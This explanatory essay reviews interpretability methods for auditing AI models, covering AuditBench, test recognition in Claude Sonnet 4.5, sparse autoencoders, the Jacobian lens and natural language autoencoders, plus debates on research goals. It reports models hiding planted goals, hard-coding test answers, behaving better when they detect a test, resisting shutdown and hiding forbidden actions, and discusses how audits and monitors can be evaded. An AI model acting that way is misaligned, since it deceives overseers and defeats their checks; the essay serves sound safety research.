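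Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained the same goal into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and examined it with a dictionary that had not been trained on the invented documents. Their model also acted on biases that they had left out of the later training, so it had learned something more general than the specific biases in that training. Two prompting tricks had made the model in the original auditing game mention reward-model biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, but they almost never worked on this one. One dictionary entry was active where the model acted on a bias and on the invented documents, but in Llama before this training, the same entry responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry. The researchers already knew the goal when they picked out the entry, and they are unsure whether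 it would have helped a team that didn't.

### Fifty-six models with secrets

A single planted goal is a narrow basis for judging tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled each behaviour with either conversations that show it or documents that describe it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. These combinations give 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

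The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion | The model continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
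| Prefilling | The auditor supplies the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | The auditor adds a direction linked to honest answers | 22.3% |

In the three best results, a second model wrote a varied set of prompts for the tool. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same tools were no better than ordinary chat. None of the three requires access to activations.

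Tools that examine a model's internals helped only on easy targets. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered it by almost four percentage points. Honesty steering did badly partly because it made models confess to things they hadn't done, and the agent followed these false leads.

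Two cases show what a dictionary can and can't contribute to an audit. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the user brought up specific legislation. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, because entries about AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. With text completion, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16. Another model faked solutions to impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The dictionary showed an entry for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

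In the second case the investigator had the evidence but failed to use it, so a stronger agent might do better with the same tool. *AI Safety at the Frontier* calls Haiku 4.5 quite a weak auditor for this reason. It also warns that models with deliberately planted behaviours may be far easier to audit than models that have gone wrong on their own, which would make all the success rates too high.

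An audit also has to avoid flagging harmless models, and a benchmark in which every model has a secret doesn't test that. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent examined three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. The pair identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the others. But the saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they did, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

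### The test that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

A model can also pass an audit because it detects that it is being tested. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at detecting tests, and it behaved well when it detected one.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers responded by steering the model. They subtracted a direction v for test recognition from the activations h:

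h ← h − α · v

where α sets the strength. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

This establishes that the model's good behaviour depended partly on something that the subtraction removed, so the 0% did not measure how the model behaves when it takes a situation to be real. People could have suspected this from the model's writing, but they could not have estimated the effect from that alone. According to a system card that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

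The 8% is harder to interpret, because v may contain more than test recognition. For the later Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic calculated such directions by comparing the activations for a prompt that states the model is undergoing testing with those for a matched prompt that doesn't. Anything else that differs between the two prompts becomes part of the direction. Being tested might go along with general wariness, for instance. If u is a direction of length one for wariness, subtracting αv changes the model's wariness by

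−α · (u · v)

If α = 10, v has length one and the overlap u · v is 0.3, steering lowers wariness by 3. A less wary model might misbehave more whether or not it had recognised the test. Steering can also do general damage to a model. Researchers can check for this by subtracting a random direction of the same length.

The true rate could just as well be higher than 8%, since the steering only partly removed the model's recognition of tests. A model that can no longer notice an obviously staged scene is also in a state that may never occur in ordinary use. The result is much more useful as evidence that the original test failed than as an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves.

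Another useful check would be to rewrite the tests so that they look real, which has different side effects from steering because it doesn't directly edit the model's activations. If both methods increased misbehaviour, it would be hard to attribute the increase to an accidental overlap between directions.

### Why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to dangerous questions

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports another study, which used steering to find out why a model gets something wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a test with two possible answers per question. When a sentence before the question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, it got 62 (48.1%) right.

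Guessing would score about 50%, while a model that knew every answer and always chose the other one would score zero. The average result therefore looks more like disruption than consistent deception, though it can't show what happened on any one question.

The researchers ruled out the explanation that the model no longer distinguished the right answer from the wrong ones, because a feature for correct answers was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases. They also ruled out that the model retrieved the right answer and swapped it at the last moment, because the attention heads that normally carry the right answer forward no longer attended to it reliably.

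A feature labeled "refuse and redirect" interferes with these heads. In ordinary conversations, it is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. It lowers the heads' attention to any text with signs of harm but has hardly any direct effect on their attention to the correct-answer feature.

A simple calculation shows how this could turn a confident answer into a coin toss. Suppose a head's matching scores are 3 for the right option and 1 for the wrong one. The softmax then gives the right option

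e³ / (e³ + e¹) ≈ 88%

of the attention that the two share. If signs of harm lower the first score by 3 and the second by 1, both scores become 0 and each option gets 50%.

Subtracting the refuse-and-redirect feature restored accuracy to 93%, even when it was subtracted in only some of the middle-layer heads. If signs of harm on the right option stop the heads from attending to it, removing those signs should also fix the answers, but this did not work consistently. Making the wrong option look more harmful did raise accuracy, to 81%. Anthropic suggests that the model may spread its detection of harm over many layers and features. It also found that the refuse-and-redirect feature interacts with parts of the activations that Anthropic's dictionary doesn't capture.

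Anthropic asks readers to treat the study like preliminary results from a lab meeting. Even so, the study answers a specific question fairly well by showing that the model usually has the right answer available when it gives the wrong one. An evaluator who saw only the 48% score could not have known this. The mechanism's origin is still unknown. The base model, before its training as an assistant, gets every question right even with the harmful sentence.

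### Sparse autoencoders against simpler probes

That study relied on a single dictionary feature that did roughly what its label suggested. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared dictionaries with simpler methods on a practical task and found that the dictionaries mostly did worse.

The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. The simpler method was a linear probe, which multiplies the activations x by a list of weights w and converts the result into a probability:

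p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · x + b)))

The researchers fit w and b to examples labelled as harmful or harmless. They compared the resulting probe with probes that could use only a few entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. They expected the restricted probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a few meaningful entries would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the examples.

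They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test set included new jailbreaks, which are text added to a prompt to get around a model's safety training, and harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request to repeat a harmful question in capital letters.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using one dictionary entry could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 entries could, and it also did well on new examples of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe fitted to the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations did worse than one fitted to the real activations, so the dictionary had lost some of the relevant information.

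It isn't clear why. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case a probe can blend more concepts than a short list of entries can. It may also have the concept, but the dictionary missed it. Smith and colleagues considered the result disheartening but not decisive on its own. They gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority because other groups had also found them disappointing for probing, steering and making models forget things.

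The dictionaries did help with one task, finding flaws in the data. They showed that the harmful and harmless examples came from collections with different formatting, such as whether prompts ended in brackets, so a probe could have succeeded without detecting harm at all. The researchers removed these differences, which made the comparison fairer to the linear probe as well. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods are about as good at finding flaws of this kind.

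A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can only detect something that somebody has already thought of. That suits a developer who wants to monitor a known danger with little computation. The teams in the auditing game had no labelled examples of the hidden goal. Smith and colleagues still expect dictionaries to be useful for exploring behaviour that nobody can explain.

### The Jacobian lens

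Newer methods are meant to keep this ability to reveal the unexpected while producing output that is easier to read than a list of dictionary entries. Anthropic's researchers introduced one, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It ranks the words that the activations at a given layer make the model more likely to say, now or later.

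Suppose somebody changes one number in the vector at layer ℓ and position t very slightly. The final vectors at that position and at later ones will change slightly too. A Jacobian is the matrix of all these rates of change. It differs from one text to the next, because the same information has different uses. Knowing that a text is about France might make "Paris" more likely in one place and "euros" in another. The researchers therefore average the Jacobians over starting positions t, over later positions t′ and over 1,000 texts:

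J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average is meant to keep the effect that the information has in general, such as making the model more ready to say "France". To read an activation h, they multiply it by J(ℓ) and then apply the model's own last steps, W being the matrix that turns a final vector into token scores:

softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J(ℓ) and treats the vector at an intermediate layer as if it were the final one. The two methods agree closely in the last layers, but the J-lens also gives readable results at earlier layers.

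In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" at early layers, then "nine" and then "seven", though the model wrote only the sentence.

They also tested whether what the lens reads affects the model's answers. After asking the model to think of a sport, they swapped the lens directions for "soccer" and "rugby", and the model said it had thought of rugby. Across many categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. The researchers then split each concept's full activation pattern into the part the lens can express and the rest. The lens's part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, yet swapping it worked 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the rest.

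Part of this success follows from the method, which looks for directions that affect the model's output. The finding that these directions also matter for silent reasoning is more informative. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an intervention that stopped a model from reporting that a text was in Spanish or reasoning flexibly about it, while its automatic processing of the language continued. An auditor could also take this as a warning, because unwanted behavior that runs automatically might never show up in the lens.

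The lens also has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens to write, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, accepts the main claims and expects the lens to be useful but limited, for example for generating hypotheses in an audit. In the model with the planted goal, the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias".

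Some of the noise comes from the averaging, because a few kinds of position produce very erratic Jacobians and the original method counts them as much as any other. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a refinement, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations at each layer, calculates an average Jacobian for each group and combines these averages with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. The J++ lens also traces effects backwards through the network in a less noisy way and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. It still produces one matrix per layer, so researchers can use it wherever they used the old lens.

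### Natural language autoencoders

A list of single words leaves a lot to interpretation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train a language model to describe activations in whole sentences. Nobody has correct descriptions to train it on, so the researchers judge a description by whether a second model can reconstruct the original activations from it.

Both models start as copies of the one under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector h and writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and produces a vector R(z). Training rewards the pair for making the squared error

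‖h − R(z)‖²

as small as possible. A sparse autoencoder has the same aim, but here the code in the middle is English instead of a list of dictionary entries. The trained pairs explain 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalisers began producing gibberish while the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first train both models on summaries in which Claude guesses what a language model would be processing at a given point in a text. This works, but the verbaliser therefore starts by imitating plausible guesses.

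The researchers checked whether the descriptions relied on a secret code by rewording them and translating them into French, which made the reconstruction only slightly worse. They also edited descriptions and used the resulting change in the reconstructed vector to steer the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", replacing the rabbit in the description with a mouse produced rhymes about a mouse or a house, though the steering worked only about half the time.

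The descriptions have also led to discoveries that other evidence confirmed. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as though the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in Russian.

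No such record exists for test recognition, because nobody can look up what a model believes. The researchers instead made the model more or less likely to suspect a test and checked whether the descriptions changed too. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description indicated that the model recognised a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they counted more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it was being tested. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, and steering the model towards or away from test recognition moved the rate in the expected direction.

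The percentages themselves mean little. If a single description were wrong one time in a thousand, the chance of at least one false alarm among 50 would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Two of 50 transcripts of real programming work met the standard, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The method also missed some cases in a test about blackmail, where it detected recognition less often than it appeared openly in the model's output, probably because 50 points cover so little of a long answer.

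Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested natural language autoencoders on the planted goal from the auditing game. Agents with this tool could find the goal without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The tool had not been trained on the invented documents either, but its verbaliser began as a copy of the model with the goal, so its weights contained what that model had learned about the Oxford study. When the verbaliser wrote about known biases of reward models, it may have drawn on this knowledge as well as on the activations. This hardly matters to an auditor, because the knowledge came from the suspect model either way, but it leaves open whether the description shows what the model was processing at that moment.

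### Invented thoughts

This is an instance of a general objection, that a verbaliser can infer things the activations don't contain because it is a capable language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this the most worrying possibility, and they can't tell which part of an activation led to which sentence. Yogesh concludes in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that the method may fail both as a way to understand models and as a safety tool, because the verbaliser could make up the thoughts that a monitor is supposed to detect.

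People can check a verbaliser's claims about the text the model is reading, and some of these claims are made up. For a passage about Korean historical records, one verbaliser's description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Such false claims are common, and further training did not make them rarer. The false claims usually relate to the passage's subject, and claims about general themes are more often right than claims about details. A claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

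The reconstruction provides only a weak check. Deleting a true claim usually worsens the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is unreliable for any single claim, and false claims that fit the subject help more than irrelevant ones. This is to be expected from two copies of the same model. If both associate Korean kings with a certain pattern of activations, mentioning a king will help the reconstructor find that pattern whether or not a king appears in the text. The same could happen with a sentence such as "the model suspects a test".

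So a description is best used as a hypothesis. In one case, somebody had rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this hypothesis, as it showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question. Generating a description at every token would be impractical, because a transcript of 10,000 tokens would require about five million tokens of descriptions.

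### Understanding or useful correlation

The objection to verbalisers is one version of a broader doubt, that these methods find signals that correlate with a behaviour but don't explain it. The linear probe for harmful intent, for example, shows that the information is present, which is the first of Harding's three criteria for a representation, but not that the model uses it.

Several of the other results go further and show causation. Subtracting the refuse-and-redirect feature brought back the right answers, which would not have happened if the feature were a mere correlate of wrong ones. Replacing "soccer" with "rugby" made the model misreport its own choice, the kind of induced mistake that Harding's third criterion requires. But each finding covers one narrow behaviour, and the failed prediction about signs of harm shows that an intervention can succeed even when the explanation behind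 it is very incomplete.

A method's usefulness is separate from how much understanding it provides. Yogesh compares understanding and usefulness to two scoreboards, and worries that researchers who try to keep both will end up looking only at usefulness. The audits give this worry some support. The best tool in AuditBench gets a model to continue plain text, and an auditor learns almost nothing from it about how the model works. The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku explains much more, but someone who only wanted right answers could just delete the harmful sentence.

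Researchers who favour practical tests reply that testing a finding on a task keeps them from fooling themselves. Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that success on a real problem is evidence that a finding reflects the model rather than an artefact of the analysis, provided that the method also beats simple alternatives such as prompting. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* goes further, arguing that without measurable gains on a useful task it is unclear whether understanding is improving at all. That seems too strong, since researchers learned a good deal from the modular-addition networks, which were not useful for anything. But the comparison with probes did show that the dictionaries were losing information that matters for safety, which years of better reconstruction scores had not revealed.

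Even a useful audit gives little assurance when it finds nothing. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and an audit finds it 58% of the time, the best rate in AuditBench, without ever raising a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model has such a behaviour is still

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

The audit has roughly halved the risk. To lower it to 0.1%, the audit would have to miss fewer than 1 in 100 of the models with hidden problems.

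## Why research groups set different goals

An audit that halves the chance of a hidden problem helps a developer who has to decide next month whether to release a model, but it helps much less if the goal is to show that the model has no hidden problem. Research groups have adopted both kinds of goal. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have publicly moved from goals like ruling out hidden problems towards goals like reducing the risk of them.

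### What the groups have said they want

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) sets out the hopes behind Anthropic's early work. For safety, Olah wanted researchers to be able to make claims such as "a model will never lie". Machine learning normally measures average performance on familiar kinds of input, but this claim would have to hold even in the worst case on unfamiliar ones. Olah suggested that researchers might be able to cover everything a model can do by going through a complete set of its features one by one. He called this idea vague and highly speculative. It would require undoing superposition and making the analysis work on very large models.

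Olah also explained why he began with the smallest parts. Researchers who look inside a network for a concept they expect will often find evidence for it even if they are wrong. For example, an image model may detect snouts, fur and eyes one layer before it combines them into a dog's head. A linear probe on the earlier layer will seem to find a dog-head detector, because the separate parts predict the head well. Claims about small circuits are easier to check, in some cases almost mathematically, and he wanted to build descriptions of larger structures on top of them.

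In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the goal to a medical scan. He wanted a check-up that would probably find a wide range of problems, including a tendency to deceive, and he bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal for 2027 was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems". Detecting most problems is a weaker goal than showing that a model never lies, although Amodei still hoped to reveal a model's inner workings fully.

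Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once shared the ambitious hopes. After interviewing him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025, Wiblin reported that Nanda now thought the most ambitious vision was "probably dead". On 1 December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had stopped trying to reverse engineer models completely. Its priority was to help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

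In their scheme, a researcher first picks a North Star, a real problem that somebody has to solve along the way, such as finding evidence that a model is scheming. Since the models that matter most don't exist yet, the researcher then picks a proxy task, which can be measured on today's models and should track progress on the real problem. The researcher tries the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model.

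Leo Gao soon replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the ambitious programme was far from dead. Gao was giving a personal opinion and pointed out that OpenAI's interpretability team doesn't necessarily share it.

A year later, on 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had also changed its focus. Its main aim had been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on research that is likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction. It is also continuing some basic science on model cognition and how training generalises.

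The two teams gave different reasons. DeepMind's team cited its disappointment with earlier results and the rapid progress in AI, which had opened up new problems to study. Lindsey starts from what safety work now requires. Claude and other models have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take, so somebody has to find out why. Models also do more of their processing without writing it down. Anthropic's decision is therefore good evidence that other work has become more urgent, but only weak evidence that full reverse engineering is impossible.

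### Whether anyone can reverse engineer a large model

Nanda, Engels and colleagues credit interpretability with several useful applications, but they say all of them came from a highly incomplete understanding of the models. They think near-complete reverse engineering is still far out of reach. They cannot rule out that it would work with more time and investment, and they do not ask anyone to stop trying.

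Gao is optimistic because of the progress from the circuit that picks "Mary" in GPT-2 small to the far simpler circuits in OpenAI's weight-sparse models three years later. Gao thinks that better measures and steady work to improve scores on them could lead to a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018. By studying that model, researchers would then learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

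The weight-sparse models needed special training, but Gao guesses that researchers can extend the method to existing models. Those models can be very large, though. Kimi K3 has 24,000 times as many weights as GPT-1, which had about 117 million. The Alignment Research Center is stuck on a network with only 432 weights.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that size alone may prevent people from understanding large language models, because nobody should expect to compress a model of about a terabyte into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. A rough calculation seems to support them. At four bits per weight, a model with 2.8 trillion weights takes up 1.4 terabytes. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day over 40 years would read about 1.75 billion words, or some 10 gigabytes of text, which is less than 1% of the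 model's size.

But a large object can have a short description, just as the carrying rule covers every entry in the adding table. Olah hoped for something in between. He had seen image models whose features form families, such as the same curve detector at many different angles. He compared such a model to a large database, which people can understand because somebody has organised it. Whether a language model's features are organised well enough for this is an empirical question. The commenter who objected that a person can't hold all the detail a model absorbs would probably answer that you can know how a database is organised without knowing what is in it.

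Hendrycks and Hiscott also compared neural networks to other complex systems that scientists study through larger patterns. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracking every molecule in the atmosphere, and psychologists seldom explain a decision neuron by neuron. Olah agreed that most of the work should eventually happen at a higher level, but he argued that theories at that level need support from more detailed ones. For example, the ideal gas law is very accurate until the gas condenses into a liquid, and then it fails completely. Predicting that failure requires a theory of the molecules. In AI safety, people usually worry about the exceptions, so Olah's reply seems strong, provided that the detailed theory is achievable.

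There may also be no single explanation of a model. A mathematician who commented on Gao's post asked whether a model might have a good mechanistic explanation for each small region of its possible inputs, but none for all inputs. These regional explanations would still let an investigator explain a particular answer. They would be a poor basis for a claim about every input, because someone would also have to show that the regions cover all possible inputs.

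Nobody has ruled out the ambitious programme, but its supporters are relying on results that don't exist yet. Some have become more hopeful, including Cammarata, who thinks the outlook may be "far better than I'd feared" because neurons turned out to be easier to interpret than researchers had believed. His critics doubt that interpretable neurons bring researchers much closer to understanding the whole computation.

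### Critics of the whole programme

Other critics object to mechanistic interpretability even in its more modest forms. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reviewed a long list of ways interpretability was supposed to reduce the risks of AI, and found nearly all of them unconvincing. He criticised Olah's idea of checking a model by going through its features, arguing that a feature is not dangerous in itself. A network with a feature for guns may be dangerous, or it may just be able to recognise a gun. In Segerie's view, danger depends on how the features combine, so a list of them does not show whether a model is dangerous, just as a list of atoms does not show whether a substance is poisonous.

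This is a good objection to a plain list of features. It has less force against circuits, which are meant to show how features combine. For instance, Anthropic's study of wrong answers to dangerous questions found a "refuse and redirect" feature and traced which attention heads it interfered with. But to provide Olah's assurance, researchers would have to trace all the combinations that matter, and a model has vastly more combinations than features.

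Segerie also thought that using interpretability to audit models for deception was out of reach and that other precautions were more promising. The first claim now looks too pessimistic, since teams have used tools that examine a model's internals to find goals that other researchers had planted. The second has held up better, because such tools did worse than simple prompting tricks in AuditBench.

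Hendrycks and Hiscott want to study a model's internals by finding patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something such as honesty, and then controlling them. They object to starting from individual neurons and circuits. Their approach is close to the steering that Anthropic used to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested, which is also the main example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Sparse autoencoders did no better than steering in that case, despite the work that had gone into them. Hendrycks welcomed DeepMind's change of course in a comment and thanked Nanda for announcing it, because "most people pivot quietly", but added that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable.

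Olah's dog-head example is a warning against the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, since a direction that seems to represent honesty may represent several things that tend to occur with honesty. Researchers can reduce this problem by changing the direction and checking whether behaviour changes as expected, but they can't entirely remove it, as the uncertainty about wariness and test recognition in Sonnet 4.5 showed.

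Chris Potts, who later called Cammarata's essay little more than a guess, defended interpretability against its sceptics in 2025. His main argument was that behavioural tests can't by themselves support general claims about how safe a model is, because they cover only the cases somebody thought to try. This is a good answer to anyone who would rely on behaviour alone, but Hendrycks and Hiscott can accept it, since they disagree only about where inside the model to look. Potts's position is also compatible with the pragmatic programme, and DeepMind's team lists him among the people who made some of its points earlier.

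### Whether partial methods will outlast today's models

Gao argues for deeper understanding mainly because future AI will probably look very different from current models. A developer who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. Gao compares working without this knowledge to repairing a program by changing settings that sound vaguely relevant until the fault goes away, which may well work but leaves nobody knowing what will break the repair.

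Nanda, Engels and colleagues expect the first really dangerous systems to look fairly similar to today's language models, at least if they arrive soon. If AI changes more than that, they think researchers who keep studying the newest models will adapt. They also doubt that the ambitious programme would survive such a change better, because much of what mechanistic researchers discover does not carry over to new models either. They advise anyone who does expect a big change to choose topics that have stayed relevant for years across different designs. One of their two examples was the superposition of features. Ten months later, Cammarata argued that superposition had been the wrong explanation for the best-known cases, which shows how hard it is to guess which topics will last.

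Recent events support Gao's worry about partial methods. In December 2025, DeepMind's team recommended reading the chain of thought as one of the first things to try. Doing so had been enough to explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown. Nine months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is often too short to contain the information a monitor needs. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns more generally that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

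Lindsey starts from the same decline as Gao but reaches a different conclusion. If reading a model's outputs is becoming less reliable, Anthropic needs monitors that read the model's activations, and needs them soon. These methods will also be partial, but Lindsey's argument only requires them to work for the models Anthropic is about to deploy.

Partial methods may also become less effective as people use them. One commenter on Gao's post argued that many safety methods find a warning signal and then optimise against it, which favours models that don't set it off. Suppose a developer discards every model that an audit flags and trains another, until one passes. If the audit always misses the same kinds of problem, repeating it can't lower the risk that remains after a clean result. Using the audit's score directly in training is riskier, because it may teach a model to hide the problem instead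 of removing it. The commenter expected ambitious interpretability to have more potential. Researchers who understood the cause of a problem could correct it at the source, and a fuller account of the model might be harder to evade. Another commenter thought this understated the danger for methods that read a model's outputs, because in the worst case a model could encrypt its reasoning.

Pragmatists can accept most of this. A method with limited potential is still worth having if nothing better will be ready in time, and nobody has yet shown that a more complete explanation is harder for a model to evade.

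### Whether progress needs a practical task

DeepMind's team formed its view of measurement largely through its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. For most of that time, the team judged the autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active entries. Nanda, Engels and colleagues now consider this a significant tactical mistake. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error meant, or how small it had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. In the first six months after the method's initial success, the team learned little about whether it would give them what they wanted. They learned much more by testing it on tasks such as detecting harmful prompts.

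Gao agrees that a field needs good feedback but denies that the feedback has to come from practical tasks. Gao suggests simulating a model's activations from people's explanations and testing circuits with causal scrubbing. Both tests measure understanding more directly than an audit does, and existing methods score far below perfect on the strictest versions.

Few researchers want to write papers that use a stricter measure, because their results will look no more impressive than earlier ones. Gao thinks the field has to solve this by valuing rigour more. The proposal is sensible, but it relies on researchers rewarding one another for modest-looking results, whereas outsiders can see whether a method works on a practical task.

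The two positions overlap more than their slogans suggest. DeepMind's team counts the auditing game, which tests whether investigators can understand a model, as a proxy task. When research aims to explain something and understanding it matters for the larger goal, the team accepts any falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, even one with no obvious link to safety. Wang and colleagues' trick with the extra "Mary" qualifies by this standard. The team also does not insist on simple methods for their own sake, and it would welcome a complicated method from the ambitious programme if it verifiably worked.

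Yogesh, who fears that practical scores will replace understanding as the goal, notes that studying a model's internals takes extra tools and analysis. Reviewers nonetheless compare the results with those of simple methods that need neither. The work that survives is the work that beat the simple methods, which may not be the work that taught researchers the most. Yogesh would prefer that researchers commit openly either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

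DeepMind's own account partly supports this charge. The team distinguishes research that explains something about models from research that develops methods, and says that methods must compete with simple baselines. It adds that, in practice, interpretability contributes to safety mostly through methods, because facts about a present-day model seldom apply directly to future ones. So most of the work the team values is judged by practical results. But researchers can just as easily end up pursuing a measure of pure understanding instead of what they care about, as happened with reconstruction error.

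Practical tasks can also mislead, as DeepMind's team itself warns. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and fail on any serious deception. The team's remedy is to keep asking how a method could succeed on the task without solving the real problem, and to change the task if that happens.

### Curiosity or a stated use

Olah argued in 2023 that a young field with no settled framework does best when researchers follow their own tastes, including their sense of beauty. He expected this to produce more than reasoning backwards from safety goals would, because nobody understood the subject well enough to know which research those goals required.

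Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, made the point more forcefully in a comment on DeepMind's announcement. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them, and considering only plans that would produce benefits within ten years. He thinks it is nearly impossible to say in advance what the most important breakthroughs will be good for.

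Newton and Darwin are limited evidence for undirected research, because we remember them for succeeding and forget the people who followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing. To learn which approach leads to more discoveries, we would have to count the failures of both, which nobody in the debate has done. Nanda, Engels and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce a larger share of the great discoveries, but they argue that interpretability has too much of it anyway, because it is the kind of work researchers find most appealing.

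They also leave more room for curiosity than Ngo's criticism implies. In exploratory projects, researchers pick a promising setting, such as the behaviour of a current reasoning model, and study whatever seems interesting. After a fixed period, they have to show that they have learned something by applying it successfully to a task, which they may choose afterwards. The team tries to find out within about two weeks whether an idea shows any promise. A researcher can continue after that, but should make a deliberate decision to do so. The team doesn't count toy networks or GPT-2 small as promising settings without a special argument, because it thinks they are too likely to have quirks of their own.

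That last rule would exclude much of the work Gao admires. It might also have excluded the modular addition study that Nanda himself led, which showed more clearly than any earlier work what a complete explanation could look like.

Lindsey's team at Anthropic was already working in a way that fell between the two. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team would take an interesting question or behaviour and try every available tool until it understood what was going on. Lindsey found practical tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful during the research, and was wary of focusing on them too much. DeepMind's team thinks Anthropic's team is unusually successful at working this way, but does not expect the approach to suit many other researchers.

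Another commenter questioned whether curiosity deserves so much credit, because it was also long the main driver of progress in AI, and so of the dangers that safety researchers now worry about. Ngo replied that early AI researchers had been trying to understand cognition. He thinks that with the rise of deep learning, the field paused that effort to optimise measurable performance. If he is right, AI researchers as a whole once made the same choice that he now sees interpretability researchers making.

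### How much time remains

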